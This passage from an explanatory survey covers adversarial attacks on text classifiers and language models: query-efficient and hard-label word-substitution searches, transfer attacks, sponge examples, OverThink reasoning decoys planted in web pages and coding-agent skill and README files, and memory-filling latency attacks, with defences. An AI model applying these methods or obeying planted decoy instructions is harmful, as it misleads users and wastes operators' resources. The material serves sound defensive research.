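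These reviews average about 20 words, and longer texts need more deletion tests. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, try to save queries by deleting larger pieces first. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half that mattered more and repeats this until one word remains. In a 200-word review, it finds an influential word in about 16 queries, while testing every word takes 200.

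That shortcut can miss an influential word in the half that matters less overall. On long film reviews, successful attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, took an average of 484 queries with BinarySelect and 425 with word-by-word testing. BinarySelect also changed more of the text (9%, compared with 7%), which suggests that it found less influential words, so the attack had to test replacements for more of them.

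Belde and colleagues' best method for these reviews deletes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then tests the words within it. It needed 362 queries and succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% for word-by-word testing. They report a reduction in queries of up to 25.82% and give the fall from 484 to 362 as an example, but the method used only 15% fewer queries than word-by-word testing. Against Llama 3, a more recent language model, three versions of the sentence method needed 436 to 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 for word-by-word testing.

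Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reported that leading methods usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries to produce one adversarial example, and that their own method cut the average by a factor of 3 to 30. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary users could carry out such attacks on deployed models. The five models they used (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet) date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

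| Attack | Change | Average queries | Short film reviews misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Word substitutions | 85–135 | 80–100% |
| TypoAttack | Misspellings | 339–381 | 50–90% |
| ChecklistAttack | Substitutions from a fixed list | About 2 | 10–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. Every misclassification rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the researchers tested very few texts on each model. The differences in query counts are more convincing because they are large. Vitorino and colleagues argue that an attacker may be unable to send hundreds of similar queries to one deployed model, so an attack that often fails but needs only two queries may be more practical. This would suit a spammer who has many messages and does not mind which get through.

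### Searching with labels alone

Researchers disagree about whether attackers can usually see a model's confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) calls it unrealistic to assume they can, and *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that providers can easily hide scores to prevent easy attacks. Vassilev and colleagues, however, describe cloud services that return either labels or confidence scores, so what an attacker sees depends on the service.

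An attacker learns very little from deletion tests without confidence scores. In the earlier invented example, deleting "terrible" lowered the classifier's confidence from 96% to 58%, but the label remained "negative". An attacker who saw only labels would see "negative" after all nine deletions and could not rank the words by their effect on the classifier.

Many hard-label attacks therefore begin with a heavily altered text that already fools the model and work back towards the original. Maheshwary and colleagues state the problem as

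maximise Sim(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ F(x)

where Sim is the similarity between the original text *x* and the altered text *x*′. The attacker can compute Sim without the target model, so the search still has a number to improve. Each query only checks whether the text still fools the model. Their attack has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes or 30% of the words are different.
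2. Put each original word back on its own and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Carry these out in order, starting with the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop before the correct label returns.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to find better synonyms for the words that are still different, keeping only texts that fool the model.

Suppose the first stage turns the restaurant review into "The help was horrific and we will not revert", which the classifier labels positive. Three changes in nine words slightly exceed the limit. Restoring "service" leaves the label positive, so the attack keeps the original word. Restoring either "terrible" or "return" makes the label negative again, so "horrific" and "revert" stay unless the third stage finds closer synonyms.

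After the first stage, 20.1% of the words in long film reviews differed from the originals. The second stage alone cut this to 6.0%, and both later stages together cut it to 3.1%. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) uses a similar method but saves queries by not testing every synonym for each changed word.

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which does not use the model's scores, cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.0% to 1.1%. TextFooler, which uses scores, cut it to 13.6%. Scores may still be useful, because the comparison covered accuracy, the share of words changed and grammar, but not the number of queries, and an attack with less information can make up for it by searching longer.

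*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack and several others with a limit of 100 queries per text. Under that limit, this attack succeeded on only 6.4% of Yelp reviews against BERT. The attack's original paper reported that it cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 96.5% to 5.2%, a success rate of about 95%. The two studies used different samples and copies of BERT, but the query limit probably explains most of the gap.

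Liang and colleagues criticise the practice of starting from a heavily altered text because repairing it uses up queries. Their own attack, PivotAttack, starts from the original and looks for a small set of words that holds the label in place. For a candidate set *S*, it estimates

p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when *S* is kept and other words are randomly changed

by submitting many versions of the text and counting how often the label survives. Each answer is only a label, but the average over many answers works like a score. In one film review, "great" was not enough to hold the label, but "great" and "character" together were. The attack then replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

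The table shows success rates under the limit of 100 queries. The rival in each case is the best of seven other hard-label attacks.

| Target | Yelp, PivotAttack | Yelp, best rival | Short film reviews, PivotAttack | Short film reviews, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 9.7% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | 39.8% | 38.6% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, not fine-tuned | 16.1% | 14.1% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
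| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 3.7% | 32.1% | 30.0% |

PivotAttack's lead over the other attacks is mostly small. When it chose words at random, its success rate on Yelp reviews against a recurrent network fell only from 16.8% to 13.7%, so much of its success did not depend on finding the right set of words. The type of text and the target's training mattered more. All the attacks did much better on short reviews than on Yelp reviews, and the fine-tuned Qwen model was harder to fool than the version without fine-tuning.

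Hard-label attacks also work on commercial language models, at least in research settings. *LBA* (2026) tests a new attack, designed for small query budgets, on six models including GPT-4o, and reports that it clearly outperforms earlier hard-label methods.

### Do white-box results say anything about closed models?

Developers keep the parameters of closed models private, so outsiders cannot compute the models' gradients. An attacker can instead build an adversarial text on a substitute model and submit it to the closed one. In the usual method, described by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker trains the substitute and uses its gradients to build the text. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers, which requires querying the target. Others attack several models at once in the hope that a text that fools all of them will also fool the target.

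Maheshwary and colleagues tested transfer by building altered texts against one model and giving them to another. The first four rows below cover long film reviews, and the last two cover natural language inference. ESIM and InferSent are older inference models.

| Built against | Tested on | Original accuracy | After transfer | After direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
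| BERT | Recurrent network | 89.8% | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Recurrent network | BERT | 90.0% | 80.8% | 1.1% |
| Recurrent network | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| BERT | ESIM | 86.0% | 53.0% | 4.1% |
| BERT | InferSent | 84.0% | 38.5% | 4.1% |

Direct attacks on the models almost always succeeded, but most of the film reviews that fooled one model did not fool another. Texts transferred between models much better in natural language inference, perhaps because the sentences were very short and the attack changed about 17% of the words, compared with 3% in the reviews. The attack also repairs each text until it only just fools the first model, which leaves little margin for fooling a second. An attacker who expected to transfer the texts could stop the repairs earlier and accept more visible changes.

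These texts came from a hard-label attack on small models, so the table does not directly measure how well white-box attacks transfer to closed systems. Other evidence is mixed. The six-token trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for GPT-2 worked almost as well on a larger version, but the two models were closely related. The character-level and word-level attacks that Bethany and colleagues built on substitute models rarely worked against modern fact-checking systems. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection by training a copy of its model and using what they learned from it to attack the real system.

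An attack is more likely to transfer when both models have the weakness for the same reason. If two classifiers learned from the same dataset that a certain word signals a contradiction, that word may mislead both. An edit that happens to cross the boundary between two labels in one model is less likely to work on another. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies that found overlapping boundaries in different models, and others that linked successful transfer to the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

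A successful white-box attack is strong evidence of a weakness in the model tested, but only a reason to suspect similar weaknesses in a closed model. A failed white-box attack doesn't prove that the tested model is robust, because the gradient estimate can miss an edit that works. Developers still have good reason to run white-box attacks on their own models, because they test how a system holds up against an attacker who knows everything about it.

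### Edits made blindly

Some attackers use neither the target model nor a substitute. They add spaces, misspell words or copy a trick that worked elsewhere, without learning why it works. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's service for detecting abusive comments. The experimenters could see the scores, but someone else could copy the trick without seeing them.

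Real attackers may rely on simple methods more than the research suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that judged images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than the optimisation methods common in research papers. The result may not apply to text. The study also covered only uncertain samples, so it would have missed any attack that fooled the detector completely.

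### Access and the unit of text

An attacker with any level of access to the model may change letters, words or whole sentences. The grid below has at least one example of each combination.

| Access | Characters | Words | Sentences or inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | HotFlip | HotFlip's word version | Search for a universal trigger |
| Score-based | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Jia and Liang's ten-word distractor |
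| Hard-label | Chen and colleagues' crude edits | PivotAttack | SCPN paraphrases |
| Transfer without queries | DeepWordBug on a substitute model | TextFooler on a substitute model | A published universal trigger |
| Blind noise | Random keyboard typos | Random synonyms | A random distracting sentence |

The grid leaves out grey-box access because an attacker with partial knowledge normally uses one of the other approaches, such as transfer from a similar model. DeepWordBug and TextFooler each appear twice because an attacker can run the same program on the target model or on a substitute.

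How useful each kind of access is depends on the unit of text the attacker changes. HotFlip's gradient estimate compares two characters or words in the same position, so it cannot rank paraphrases that change the length and order of a sentence. A paraphrase attack gains less from gradients, but it can work with very few labels from the model. SCPN's attack only checked whether any of its ten paraphrases changed the model's answer.

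## How do attacks on integrity differ from attacks on availability?

Nearly all the attacks described so far are meant to produce a wrong output, such as a classifier labelling a complaint as praise. An attacker can also leave the answers alone and make them slow, expensive or impossible to get. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity attack as deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that suit the attacker. They define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system.

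### A wrong answer or a high cost

These aims require different goal functions. In the table, *x* is a text that the model *F* handles correctly, *x*′ is the attacker's text, and C(x′) is the time, energy or number of tokens used to process *x*′.

| Aim | Goal function | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, untargeted | F(x′) ≠ F(x) | Any wrong output |
| Integrity, targeted | F(x′) = t | The particular wrong output *t* |
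| Availability | maximise C(x′) | As much delay or expense as possible |

In research on poisoning, "targeted" instead describes an attack that changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs.

An integrity attack either succeeds or fails on a given text, so researchers report the share of texts on which it succeeds. An availability attack that increases the time or computation a model uses has no set threshold for success, so researchers usually report how many times the usage rose. A tenfold rise may matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose a shopping assistant takes 2 seconds to reply, with the model taking 0.2 seconds and loading web pages taking the rest. Making the model ten times slower lengthens the reply to 3.8 seconds, less than twice the original time.

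In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise most earlier work for measuring the load on the model without checking whether the whole service fails. They argue that the outcome also depends on how much spare time the system has, whether delays pile up, whether users share resources and what the system does with a late answer.

An attacker targeting availability can use response time to guide the search, even when the service hides its confidence scores. TextFooler, an integrity attack, uses the model's probabilities for this. Response time is a noisy measure because network delays and other users' traffic also affect it.

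The other two goals in the NIST taxonomy are privacy and misuse. Prompt injection can serve several of the four goals. Instructions hidden in a web page could make a chatbot summarise the page wrongly (integrity), forward a user's emails (privacy) or do a long background task before answering (availability). They can also harm availability without adding work, for example by telling the chatbot not to use its search function.

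### When errors alone make a system useless

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. This older definition does not involve time or energy. The standard example is a poisoned spam filter.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack by Nelson and others on Bayesian filters, which learn how often each word occurs in spam and in genuine mail. The attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on these messages as spam began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more genuine mail.

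Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 genuine emails, of which 200 contain "meeting", and 1,000 spam emails, of which 10 do. The word is then 20 times as common in genuine mail (20% against 1%), so it counts strongly in a message's favour. If the attacker adds 250 spam emails that all contain "meeting", the share in spam becomes

(10 + 250) / (1,000 + 250) = 20.8%

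and the word no longer favours either label. If the attacker does this to thousands of ordinary words at once, genuine mail loses most of the evidence in its favour, and one "free" or "offer" may be enough to block it.

The spammer who sent a filter a harmless message so that his sales pitch would get through later was attacking the filter's integrity. He poisoned its training data to let in one kind of bad message. Nelson and others also poisoned the training data, but they attacked availability by making the filter block so many good messages that a user would have to switch it off or search the junk folder by hand. They assumed that the attacker knew the filter's training method and data.

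Each blocked email is a wrong output, so the attack could also count as an untargeted integrity attack repeated many times. It becomes an attack on availability when errors are so common that users can no longer rely on the service. In the NIST definition, "reliable" covers this case and "timely" covers exhausted resources.

Attacks that cause mass errors lower the model's accuracy, so ordinary performance checks usually reveal them, as Vassilev and colleagues note. An attack on resources can leave every answer correct, and Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only answer quality may then miss it.

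### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks usually flood a server with traffic. A sponge example is a single input of normal size that takes far more time and energy to process than other inputs of the same size.

An attacker can make a model do more computation by making the tokeniser produce more tokens. In the researchers' example, a common vocabulary splits a rare 16-letter word into four tokens. One typing error raises this to seven, and replacing every second letter with a slash raises it to 16. The same character edits mislead classifiers, but here the attacker needs only the extra tokens, not a wrong answer.

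A longer output usually costs more than a longer input. A translator or chatbot runs once for every token it produces, and each run looks back over the input and everything written so far. For *n* input tokens and *m* output tokens, a simple model of the cost is

C = Σₜ₌₁ᵐ [a + b(n + t)] = am + bnm + bm(m + 1)/2

where *a* is the fixed cost of a run and *b* is the cost of looking back at one token. Doubling both *n* and *m* doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the other two. The attacker sets *n* directly but can influence *m* only through the model's behaviour, because generation continues until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

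Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random texts, measures the energy or time the model takes to process each one, and keeps the tenth that take the most. It then makes new texts by joining the left part of one kept text to the right part of another and changing some of the words. With white-box access, the attacker can estimate the number of operations instead of measuring energy or time.

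The table shows the energy a graphics processor used on the attack inputs, relative to natural text of the same length. The search used white-box access. The first three tasks used RoBERTa, and the others used translation models.

| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Inference | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5× | 26.6× |
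| English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| English to Russian | 2.8× | 26.4× |

For the first two tasks, random text did almost as much harm as a careful search. These tasks produce only a label, so the attacker can do little more than add input tokens, and random characters already do that. The search helped more against the German translator. The translator's inputs were too short for extra input tokens to explain a 31-fold increase, so most of the increase must have come from long outputs, which random text seldom caused.

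Image models were much harder to slow down. Most resize every picture to a fixed size and do nearly the same amount of computation on each. Sponge images raised their estimated energy use by only 1–3%.

The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only its response times. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and later worked with the company to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

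The figure of 6,000 times depends heavily on the unusually fast baseline. Natural sentences took between 53 and 253 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics processor, and they suspected that Azure was reusing stored answers. Against a baseline of 100 milliseconds, the same 6-second reply would be 60 times slower. That would still be a serious delay, but the smaller figure probably better reflects how much the attack slowed the translation model itself.

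Sponge examples transferred poorly between translation models. Examples built with white-box access to one model made it 43 times slower on a graphics processor. In a separate test, examples built from measurements of that model made three others only 1.6 to 3.3 times slower. An attacker who cannot measure the target can still use random text.

An attacker can also tamper with training so that the finished model uses more energy and time on every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. Their attacker needs to control only a few of the updates made during training, which is possible when a company pays an outside firm to train its model. They found that the attack could cancel almost all the benefit of specialised hardware, and that repairing the model might be too expensive for most users.

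This attack and the poisoned spam filter both deny service by interfering with training. The filter stays fast but gives too many wrong answers, while the model of Cinà and colleagues takes a lot of computation to run. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning which lowers accuracy may count as an attack on availability in some contexts, but their own attacks target computation.

### Longer reasoning, same answer

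Reasoning models, which became common after the work on sponge examples, gave attackers another way to raise costs. These models write out intermediate steps as reasoning tokens before answering. Users often cannot see these tokens, but generating them still costs money.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on applications that answer questions using web pages or other outside documents. The attacker hides an unrelated problem, called a decoy, in one of those documents. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

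A decoy can work well without being hard for people. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check, because each check may lead them to try again. For most tests, the researchers used Markov decision processes, problems about choosing actions in a sequence of states, which took 14,932 tokens on average.

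The attacker then improves the decoys with a search that resembles a genetic algorithm. A language model writes new decoys based on some of those that have triggered the most reasoning so far. The attacker runs each new decoy several times and averages the logarithm of the token counts, because the amount of reasoning can vary widely between runs of the same problem. The final text also includes instructions that keep the decoy out of the visible answer.

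The researchers tested a simpler version, without this search, on nine models. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1. The SQuAD questions are about Wikipedia paragraphs, the FreshQA questions are about facts, and the last three tasks require several steps of reasoning about a long story.

| Task | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens under attack | Rise | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
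|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% | 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% | 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% | 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% | 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% | 72% |

The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every row. The multiple is highest for SQuAD because o1 needed so little reasoning to answer those questions, not because the decoy worked better there, so the number of added tokens is a better guide to the harm than the headline figure of 46 times.

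On the other models' story tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points and rose by as much as 10. Each story task seems to have had only about 50 questions, so these changes amount to five to seven answers. Grok's drop from 100% to 90% on SQuAD is harder to dismiss, because that test had 100 questions and Grok had previously answered them all correctly.

The attack made GPT-5 use about 2,800 extra reasoning tokens per SQuAD question, which costs less than three cents at the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote. If an assistant consulted the same attacked page a million times, the extra cost would be about $28,000. The attack is therefore most damaging on a page that assistants consult for many people's questions.

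Later versions of the paper add newer models, and the researchers conclude that newer generations are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, the tokens used under attack rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5, and from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Fable 5, a Claude model from June 2026. But on SQuAD they fell from 4,900 for o3-mini to 2,940 for GPT-5, so the trend within OpenAI's models is less clear than the researchers suggest.

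Decoys often worked on models other than the one used to build them. Decoys built on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 use 12 times as many reasoning tokens, slightly more than the 10.5 times from decoys built on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys built on the smaller o1-mini made o1 use only 2.9 times as many.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. In skill files, which contain instructions for particular tasks, the decoys increased reasoning by a factor of 4.3 for Codex, 2.8 for Claude Code and 12.7 for OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. In README files, which describe a software project, decoys increased Claude Code's reasoning by a factor of only 1.4, but its output tokens rose from 2,495 to 6,464. The researchers explain that agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys, so the reasoning count misses much of the extra work.

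Two other attacks, ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap, also search for inputs that make a model reason for much longer. Kumar and colleagues object that both need many queries to the target, which is slow and leaves a pattern that a provider could detect.

In a comparison on o1, the OverThink paper reports that ReasoningBomb raised reasoning only 1.12 times and lowered accuracy from 100% to 80%, while OverThink raised reasoning 14.6 times with no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence about how ReasoningBomb performs in the conditions it was designed for, because the paper tested a rival method on one model and one dataset. The paper also describes ReasoningBomb inconsistently, since the text calls it a black-box attack and a comparison table says it is not.

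### One can fail without the other

On SQuAD, OverThink damaged availability but not integrity, because o1 answered every question correctly but used 46 times the usual amount of reasoning. An ordinary evasion attack damages integrity instead. When a classifier labels "The service was horrific and we will not revert" as positive, the answer is wrong but arrives as quickly as a correct one would.

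Some attacks damage both integrity and availability. CatAttack adds an irrelevant remark to a question, which more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer in its creators' tests. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, it also made o1 reason longer.

The two kinds of attack place their constraints differently. An evasion attack keeps the input close to the original while changing the output. OverThink keeps the answer close to the original and leaves the attacker much freer with the input. If *q* is the user's question, *z* the original document and *z*′ the altered one, the attacker's problem is roughly to

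maximise E[R(q, z′)] subject to A(q, z′) ≈ A(q, z)

where *R* is the number of reasoning tokens, *A* is the visible answer, and E is the average over repeated runs.

Sponge examples have even fewer constraints. Shumailov and colleagues fixed the length of the input, but the text did not have to mean anything. Attackers who type their own text into a translator may have no original meaning to preserve and no reader to deceive, so nonsense is good enough if the service accepts it.

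Meaning and appearance matter again when the text is in a document that someone else supplies or reads. If a page loses its useful content, the search system may stop retrieving it and the assistant may answer wrongly. An editor might also remove a visible decoy from the middle of an encyclopedia article. Attackers can reduce that risk by hiding text in parts of a page that a browser does not show, or by using invisible characters, which also add tokens.

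Kumar and colleagues tested two ways to place a decoy. The general version goes into any document unchanged, so it is easy to spread but also easy to recognise. The tailored version works the decoy into the facts that readers are likely to ask about, so it looks more natural and is harder to remove without damaging the article. On FreshQA, before any search for better decoys, the general version multiplied the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did by 6.4, and the tailored version multiplied it by 24.2.

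To go unnoticed, an attack that slows the model down must also leave the answer looking right. Users may blame a slow connection for a longer wait, but they will suspect something if the reply is about Markov decision processes instead of their question.

### Does one slow request delay everyone?

Providers usually run many users' requests on the same machine, but Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that one very long answer mostly does not hold up the others. They ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics card with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and had an attacker send 50–75% of the requests. The attacker's requests produced very long outputs, but other users waited only about 3–5.7% longer for the first token of their answers.

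The reason is how the software schedules requests. Older systems processed a batch of requests together and waited for the longest one to finish. With continuous batching, the software updates the batch after every token, so a new request can take a slot as soon as another finishes. A long request keeps one slot busy while short requests pass through the others.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the extra delay. If *W* is another user's wait for the first token, *T* is the time the machine needs to read the attacker's input, and *B* is the number of slots, then on average

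W(with attack) − W(without attack) ≤ T / B

For example, with 16 slots and an input that takes 0.8 seconds to read, the extra wait is at most 0.05 seconds. A longer output from the attacker does not raise this limit, because the formula does not include output length. This limit holds only if the machine has spare capacity and enough memory.

The Fill and Squeeze attack therefore targets memory. While a request is running, the server stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so longer outputs take up more space. The attack first fills the cache with long requests until the server cannot admit new ones. It then adds just enough load to make the server repeatedly suspend and restart requests that are already running.

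Restarting a long request can require recomputing everything it had produced, while the attacker pays for only a few more tokens. The attacker cannot see the cache but can estimate how full it is, because everyone's tokens arrive more slowly as it fills.

Wang and colleagues report that users waited up to 742 times as long as normal for their first token. Compared with earlier attacks, each later token took 1.5 to 4 times as long, and the attack cost 30–40% less. Their first experiment, on ordinary long-output attacks, used an eight-billion-parameter model on a card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A company that spreads requests over thousands of machines has far more memory to fill, so an attacker would probably need much more traffic to have the same effect.

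OverThink is still harmful despite the finding about long outputs. Continuous batching protects other users from an attacker's long request, but OverThink adds the extra work to ordinary users' own requests. Those users wait longer however well the server separates requests, and the operator pays for the extra reasoning.

Who pays also affects which attacks make sense. If a provider charges by the token, attackers who send their own sponge examples pay for the long outputs. If it charges a flat monthly fee, the provider pays for them. With OverThink, the attacker pays to build the decoy, but the people who run the application pay each time a model solves it.

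### What cost limits can and cannot prevent

Limiting the number of requests is not enough to protect availability because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, a sponge example increases the computation each request needs without increasing the number of requests. If a service allows 60 requests a minute and each one needs 30 times the normal computation, a single user can use as much computation in a minute as 1,800 ordinary requests.

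One proposed defense against availability attacks is to limit the time or energy a request can use. Before releasing a model, the developer measures how much natural inputs need and chooses a threshold. The system stops any request that exceeds it and returns an error. The limit applies whatever method the attacker used to increase the request's consumption.

Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from caps on the results that leave it. A cap on the length of the visible answer is the second kind. It would not stop OverThink, so the limit has to cover the hidden reasoning as well. On SQuAD, o1's visible answers averaged about 30 tokens before the attack and 40 during it, while its hidden reasoning grew from 160 tokens to 7,440.

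Even a limit in the right place has side effects. If a service stopped o1 after 2,000 reasoning tokens, an attacked SQuAD question could use at most 12.5 times the usual number of tokens instead of 46 times. This would protect the operator's budget and the other users. But if the model were still working on the decoy when it reached the limit, the cap would complete the denial of service by leaving the person who asked without an answer.

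The same cap would also stop some legitimate requests. Without any attack, o1 used an average of 1,300 reasoning tokens on the murder mysteries, so some of them probably took more than 2,000. A cap on input tokens would have a greater effect on people whose writing contains many rare names or misspellings, because a tokeniser splits such text into more pieces. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that caps can make a system less useful and less fair.

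A system could also decide in advance how much reasoning to use on a question. Some of OpenAI's models already let developers choose an effort level. Kumar and colleagues warn that if a system sets the level automatically after reading outside documents, text planted in those documents could raise it. They suggest basing the decision only on the user's question, which the attacker does not control. But a short question can require a lot of reasoning about a long document, so this method may sometimes set the level too low.

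The researchers also tried to remove the decoys before the model read them. Three commercial or open detectors of harmful prompts did not flag any decoys, probably because a mathematical puzzle contains nothing forbidden. The other results come from the tasks about long stories. Without an attack or a defence, the model used 540 reasoning tokens on these tasks and answered with 60% accuracy.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
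|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o removes irrelevant text | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| GPT-4o removes irrelevant text | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| A model paraphrases the document | General | 250 | 50% |
| A model paraphrases the document | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering the general decoy gave the worst result. The filter had evidently kept the decoy and removed the story, so the model went on reasoning about the decoy and its answers no longer addressed the question. The attack was supposed to leave the answers correct, but the defence against it caused an integrity failure.

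Kumar and colleagues call the existing defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh a judgement of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing brought the number of reasoning tokens below the normal level with the general decoy and to about 1.5 times the normal level with the tailored one, although accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. The accuracy figures are imprecise, however. With the general decoy and no defence, the model scored 100%, compared with 60% without an attack, and an added puzzle should not make a model better at understanding stories.

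## Does a defence against one kind of attack work against the others?

A cap on reasoning tokens limits how much computation an attack can waste, but it does not stop a synonym from changing a classifier's answer, because the two attacks have different goals. It is less clear whether a defence against misspellings also works against synonyms, or whether one against synonyms works against inserted sentences. The unit of text an attack changes matters much to a defender only if protection usually fails to carry over, which would mean that the units mark different weaknesses.

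### Recovering the intended word

Spelling correction assumes that software can work out which word the writer meant. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The network reads the whole sentence and guesses each word, and the classifier receives only the guesses.

The network takes in each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Terrible" and "terrilbe" therefore produce the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect. If the network does not recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second network trained on more text, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

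The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier on short film reviews. The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words that had at least four letters and were not stop words.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on attacked reviews | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition with a second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
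| Word recognition with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral-word version protected the classifier slightly better than the version with a second network, even though it got more words wrong in a separate test (10.6% compared with 6.9%). Pruthi and colleagues explain that it turns many different misspellings into the same word, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. However, when the task was judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it changed some correctly spelled names, and accuracy without any attack fell from 89% to 84%.

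Unicode cleaning relies on a similar assumption about look-alike and invisible characters. Before the tokeniser runs, software deletes characters that do not display and replaces look-alikes with ordinary letters. In English text this often restores the original exactly, without guessing from context. The tokeniser that did best on decorative lettering in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues also converts it to ordinary letters.

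Cleaning text is harder in languages other than English. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside some words, and a Cyrillic letter is correct in a Russian word, so a rule that removes both would damage legitimate text.

Neither defence fully covers the attacks the other is meant to stop. Cleaning leaves "terribke" unchanged because all its letters are ordinary. Both defences leave "horrific" unchanged because it is spelled correctly, and neither would remove an added sentence about a film.

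### A guarantee for a fixed list of words

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) assume that the attacker may replace each word only with words on a fixed list. They try to prove that no permitted combination of replacements changes the model's label. Testing every combination is impossible, because the long film reviews they tested had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions.

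Giving all interchangeable words the same vector would be simpler, but it could merge words with opposite meanings, because "good" may be linked to "bad" through a chain of words that are each similar to the next. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead use interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the model's score for every permitted text. An invented classifier shows how it works on the two-word review "terrible service". The attacker may change "terrible" to "dreadful" and "service" to "help", and each word has a vector of two numbers:

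| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 3 | 1 |
| dreadful | 2 | 2 |
| service | 0 | 1 |
| help | 1 | 0 |

The classifier adds the two vectors to get (a, b) and computes the score s = 2a + b − 4. It labels the review negative if s is above zero.

1. Find the range of each number at each position. The first word gives 2 to 3 and 1 to 2. The second word gives 0 to 1 for both numbers.
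2. Add the ranges. This puts *a* between 2 and 4, and *b* between 1 and 3.
3. Put the ends of these ranges into the formula. The lowest possible score is 2 × 2 + 1 − 4 = 1, and the highest is 2 × 4 + 3 − 4 = 7.

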